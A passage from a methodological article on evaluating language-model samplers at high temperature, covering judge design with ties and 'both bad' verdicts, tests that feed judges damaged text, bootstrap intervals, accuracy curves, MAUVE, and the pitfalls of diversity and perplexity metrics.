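The readable pairs are also a biased selection. They come mostly from easier prompts, and short texts are more likely to pass because they have fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose sampler A is readable on 90% of prompts, B is readable on only 10%, all simple requests, and B wins 60% of the pairs where both pass. A reader who saw only the win rate would choose B, even though it fails on 90% of prompts. Researchers therefore have to report both pass rates beside the win rate, and they should set the pass mark before they see any results.

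### Let the judge reject both texts

Some incoherent texts will pass the coherence check, so the judge still needs a "both bad" verdict. Researchers should report how often the judge gives this verdict, separately from ordinary ties. A high rate among pairs that passed the check suggests that it was too lenient.

Allowing ties removes false preferences, but a judge can overuse them, as MiniMax-M3 did when it tied 93% of its matches. The instructions should therefore define exactly when a tie is allowed, for example when neither text could serve as an answer to the prompt.

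*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to avoid forced choices. Suppose 100 people have to choose between two texts and split evenly. Fifty may firmly prefer one text and fifty the other, or all 100 may find both choices defensible and pick at random. The votes look the same in either case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the answers people find defensible can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when both choices are defensible, for instance by choosing a clearly defined tie.

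The problem also affects which judge researchers trust. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models with human raters on 11 tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced-choice ratings. When the researchers counted every answer a rater would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

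That figure depends on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted, because the datasets didn't record this. The researchers modelled it and varied how often someone who chose one answer would also accept another. Where a tie option isn't enough, they recommend letting raters mark every defensible answer. This takes raters more effort, but in their simulations, about 100 items rated with both methods were enough to correct a larger set of forced choices.

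### Test the judge on texts of known quality

All of these steps need a judge that recognises broken text, so researchers should test it before using it on any sampler. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, made test pairs without human ratings by damaging good answers. The program cut off the end, shuffled sentences, changed numbers, deleted names or added repeated sentences. The original is then the right choice by construction. The judge, a compressed version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, saw each pair in both orders:

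| Language | Chose the original (ties excluded) | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63.0% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67.0% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64.0% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48.0% | 17.5% |

Even in English, swapping the order of the two texts changed the judge's verdict on more than a third of pairs. Neither position had a strong advantage, since the original's win rate differed by at most 9 points between them.

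The test used only ten original answers per language. The padding figures are based on 40 judgments each, so the difference between English and Hindi is 3 mistakes against 10. The results are also weak evidence about larger judges such as GPT-4o or Claude.

KC always compared a damaged text with an intact one. To test a judge on pairs in which both texts are broken, researchers would have to damage each text by a different amount. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of graded test for automatic metrics, in which a text that has lost 20% of its content should score below one that has lost 10%.

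Researchers could test a judge by showing it pairs of copies of the same story with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words replaced at random. The damage level at which the judge starts guessing shows where its preferences stop being useful. Some pairs should be equally damaged, so that the right answer is a tie or "both bad". A more realistic test would have a model continue a fluent story at high temperature, starting from word 50 in one copy and word 150 in the other.

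Each type of damage needs its own score. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted different errors in fluent answers. On 245 items that at least one of their seven judges got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 89.7% accurate overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 80.5% accurate. Yet Sonnet detected only 59.2% of missing qualifications, while Haiku detected 70.5%. Similarly, a judge could be good at detecting mixed scripts but poor at detecting loops.

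### Compare samplers directly and tune them equally

For the readable pairs, the judge should compare the samplers directly with each other, seeing each pair in both orders. Direct comparison avoids relying on a fixed opponent, but using both orders doubles the number of calls. Each sampler should get the same number of settings to try. If the best setting is chosen on one set of prompts and its score is reported on another, a lucky result on the first set doesn't inflate the reported score.

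A bootstrap can supply the confidence intervals. The researcher draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All judgments on one prompt must stay together, because they aren't independent.

Each draw should also use the same prompts for every sampler and temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) explains that this removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others. It can also greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. The figure of 290 assumes that the two samplers in the example succeed independently. If the weaker one succeeds only on prompts where the stronger one does, about 70 are enough.

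A study that makes many comparisons also needs an upper bound on the largest true gain. La Rosa compared four truncation samplers with plain sampling on six models that kept their accuracy as temperature rose. Across 96 comparisons at temperatures 0.7 and 1, the largest observed gain was 3.3 percentage points. Resampling the questions jointly across all 96 gave an upper bound of 9.0 points on the largest true gain. The samplers showed no clear benefit, but the study couldn't rule out a moderate one.

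### Measure task accuracy at each temperature

Accuracy on tasks with known answers shows how a sampler degrades, without relying on preference judgments. La Rosa defines a model's collapse temperature as the first tested temperature at which its accuracy falls below half its accuracy at temperature 0.7. In tests of three models on two tasks at temperatures up to 2, top-p delayed collapse in three of the six cases, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it in all six.

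Llama-3.1, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 each lost at least 17 points of accuracy on the exam questions between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, mostly because of broken output. Among the responses they finished at 1.3, accuracy was within a point of greedy decoding on the same questions. For these models, the accuracy curve therefore largely measures coherence.

Tan and colleagues reduce each curve to one number, the area beneath it between temperatures 0.5 and 2. On Mistral-7b's school mathematics results, this is 0.438 for top-p, 0.523 for min-p and 0.562 for p-less. The area gives every temperature equal weight, which may not suit the reader. A sampler with 60% accuracy up to temperature 1 and 0% above it would score 0.20, while one with 40% accuracy at every temperature would score 0.40. The first is still the better choice for anyone working at temperature 1, so papers should publish the whole curve.

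These tasks are easy to score but can't measure style, and their answers are shorter than most stories. In La Rosa's test, all three models collapsed at a lower temperature on the exam questions than on the mathematics problems, which needed about half as many tokens. Stories would probably break down at even lower temperatures.

### Compare whole collections of text

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a measure of how closely a sampler's texts, taken together, resemble human writing. It works in four steps:

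1. Collect a large set of texts from people and another from the sampler. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per setting.
2. Use a language model, GPT-2 Large by default, to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. Group similar embeddings into clusters, and record the share of human texts ($P$) and sampler texts ($Q$) in each one.
4. Measure how far the two sets of shares differ.

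The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P|R) = \sum P \ln(P/R)$, which is zero when the shares match. It becomes infinite if $P$ has texts in a cluster where $R$ has none. MAUVE avoids this by comparing $P$ and $Q$ with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plotting a curve as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$x = e^{-5\,\text{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)}, \qquad y = e^{-5\,\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}$$

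The score is the area under the curve, and 1 means a perfect match. Producing text that people wouldn't write lowers $x$, and leaving out kinds of text that people do write lowers $y$. For GPT-2, top-p scored 0.94, plain sampling 0.88 and repetitive greedy output 0.02. Across eight combinations of model size and sampler, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which text seemed most human. None of those settings used a high temperature.

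MAUVE has a floor, just as win rates do. If no cluster contains both human and sampler text, the curve becomes $x=(1-\lambda)^5$, $y=\lambda^5$, and the area is

$$\frac{(5!)^2}{10!} = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.004.$$

Franca and Tong report MAUVE scores of 0.004 for both Periodic and Top-k IID, 0.006 for Mirror and 0.010 for Phrase bank. These scores clearly identify all four generators as incoherent, but they aren't useful for ranking them.

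The errors MAUVE misses depend on the model that makes the embeddings. He, Zhang and colleagues replaced ten tokens with random ones in human-written passages of about 256 tokens. With GPT-2 embeddings, the score fell from 0.961 to 0.949 when the damage was at the start, 0.898 in the middle and 0.005 at the end. GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, and MAUVE takes its embedding from the last one. With embeddings from RoBERTa, another language model, damage in any of these positions cut the score to 0.10 or less.

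GPT-2 should therefore detect text that breaks down and never recovers, but it may miss an earlier lapse. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists several other embedding models that read only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default, so they would miss a later collapse. Small samples are also a problem. Every trained model that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024.

Some other distributional measures don't flatten out in the same way. Energy distance, which Franca and Tong calculated from features such as the entities in a text, was at most 2.5 for trained models, 8.7 for Phrase bank, 11.2 for Mirror, 28.6 for Periodic and 84.3 for Top-k IID. But their compression-based measure, which looks back at most 2.5 bytes, ranked Mirror ahead of Phrase bank. Distance from human text depends on the features chosen, so it can't determine which broken text is better.

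### Why diversity and perplexity need a coherence check

Diversity scores usually measure how rarely a text repeats its own word sequences. Random words almost never form the same sequence twice, so incoherent text scores near the maximum. On eight-option science questions, Tan and colleagues found that top-p's diversity rose from 0.62 at temperature 1 to 1.00 at temperature 2, where its answers had collapsed. Min-p's diversity rose only from 0.62 to 0.64.

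Novelty scores can have the same fault. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) examined a test that asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. No family of models scored above a non-creative baseline at any temperature. To find out whether a high temperature adds useful variety, researchers should therefore measure diversity only among texts that pass the coherence check.

Low perplexity has the opposite problem. If $G$ is the distribution of a sampler's texts and $R$ is the model that scores them, the average log perplexity of texts with $L$ tokens is

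$$\frac{1}{L}\big(H(G) + \text{KL}(G|R)\big),$$

where $H(G)$ measures how varied the sampler's output is. A sampler can lower the score by matching $R$ more closely or by producing less variety. The best possible score goes to a sampler that always prints the one text $R$ considers most likely.

Predictable nonsense can also get a low perplexity score. He, Zhang and colleagues joined common four-word phrases from Wikipedia at random. Under GPT-2 Large, text made from the ten most common phrases had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real passages. High perplexity can still flag word salad, but unusually low perplexity should also prompt a check for repetitive loops.

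### When to use human raters

Human judges add little when one text is fluent and the other is gibberish, because AI judges already get those pairs right. Human judges are most useful for setting the pass mark, labelling partly broken texts and comparing readable texts of similar quality. Parupudi and colleagues call AI judges "noisy but unbiased estimators" of human views on creativity, but the agreement behind that claim came mostly from the broken answers, so it doesn't justify leaving people out of close comparisons.

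Raters should read whole texts, see several outputs per setting, and be able to reject both texts in a pair. If they still can't agree on which of two incoherent texts is better, a larger panel would only estimate the split more precisely.

When nearly every output is unusable, the user can lower the temperature, which is a good reason not to collect preferences between broken texts. Pass rates are still useful, because someone might generate many texts and keep only the readable ones. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* gives the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts as $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the pass rate. With 100 attempts per prompt, a sampler with a 3% pass rate would produce at least one readable text 95% of the time, and one with a 2% pass rate 87% of the time.
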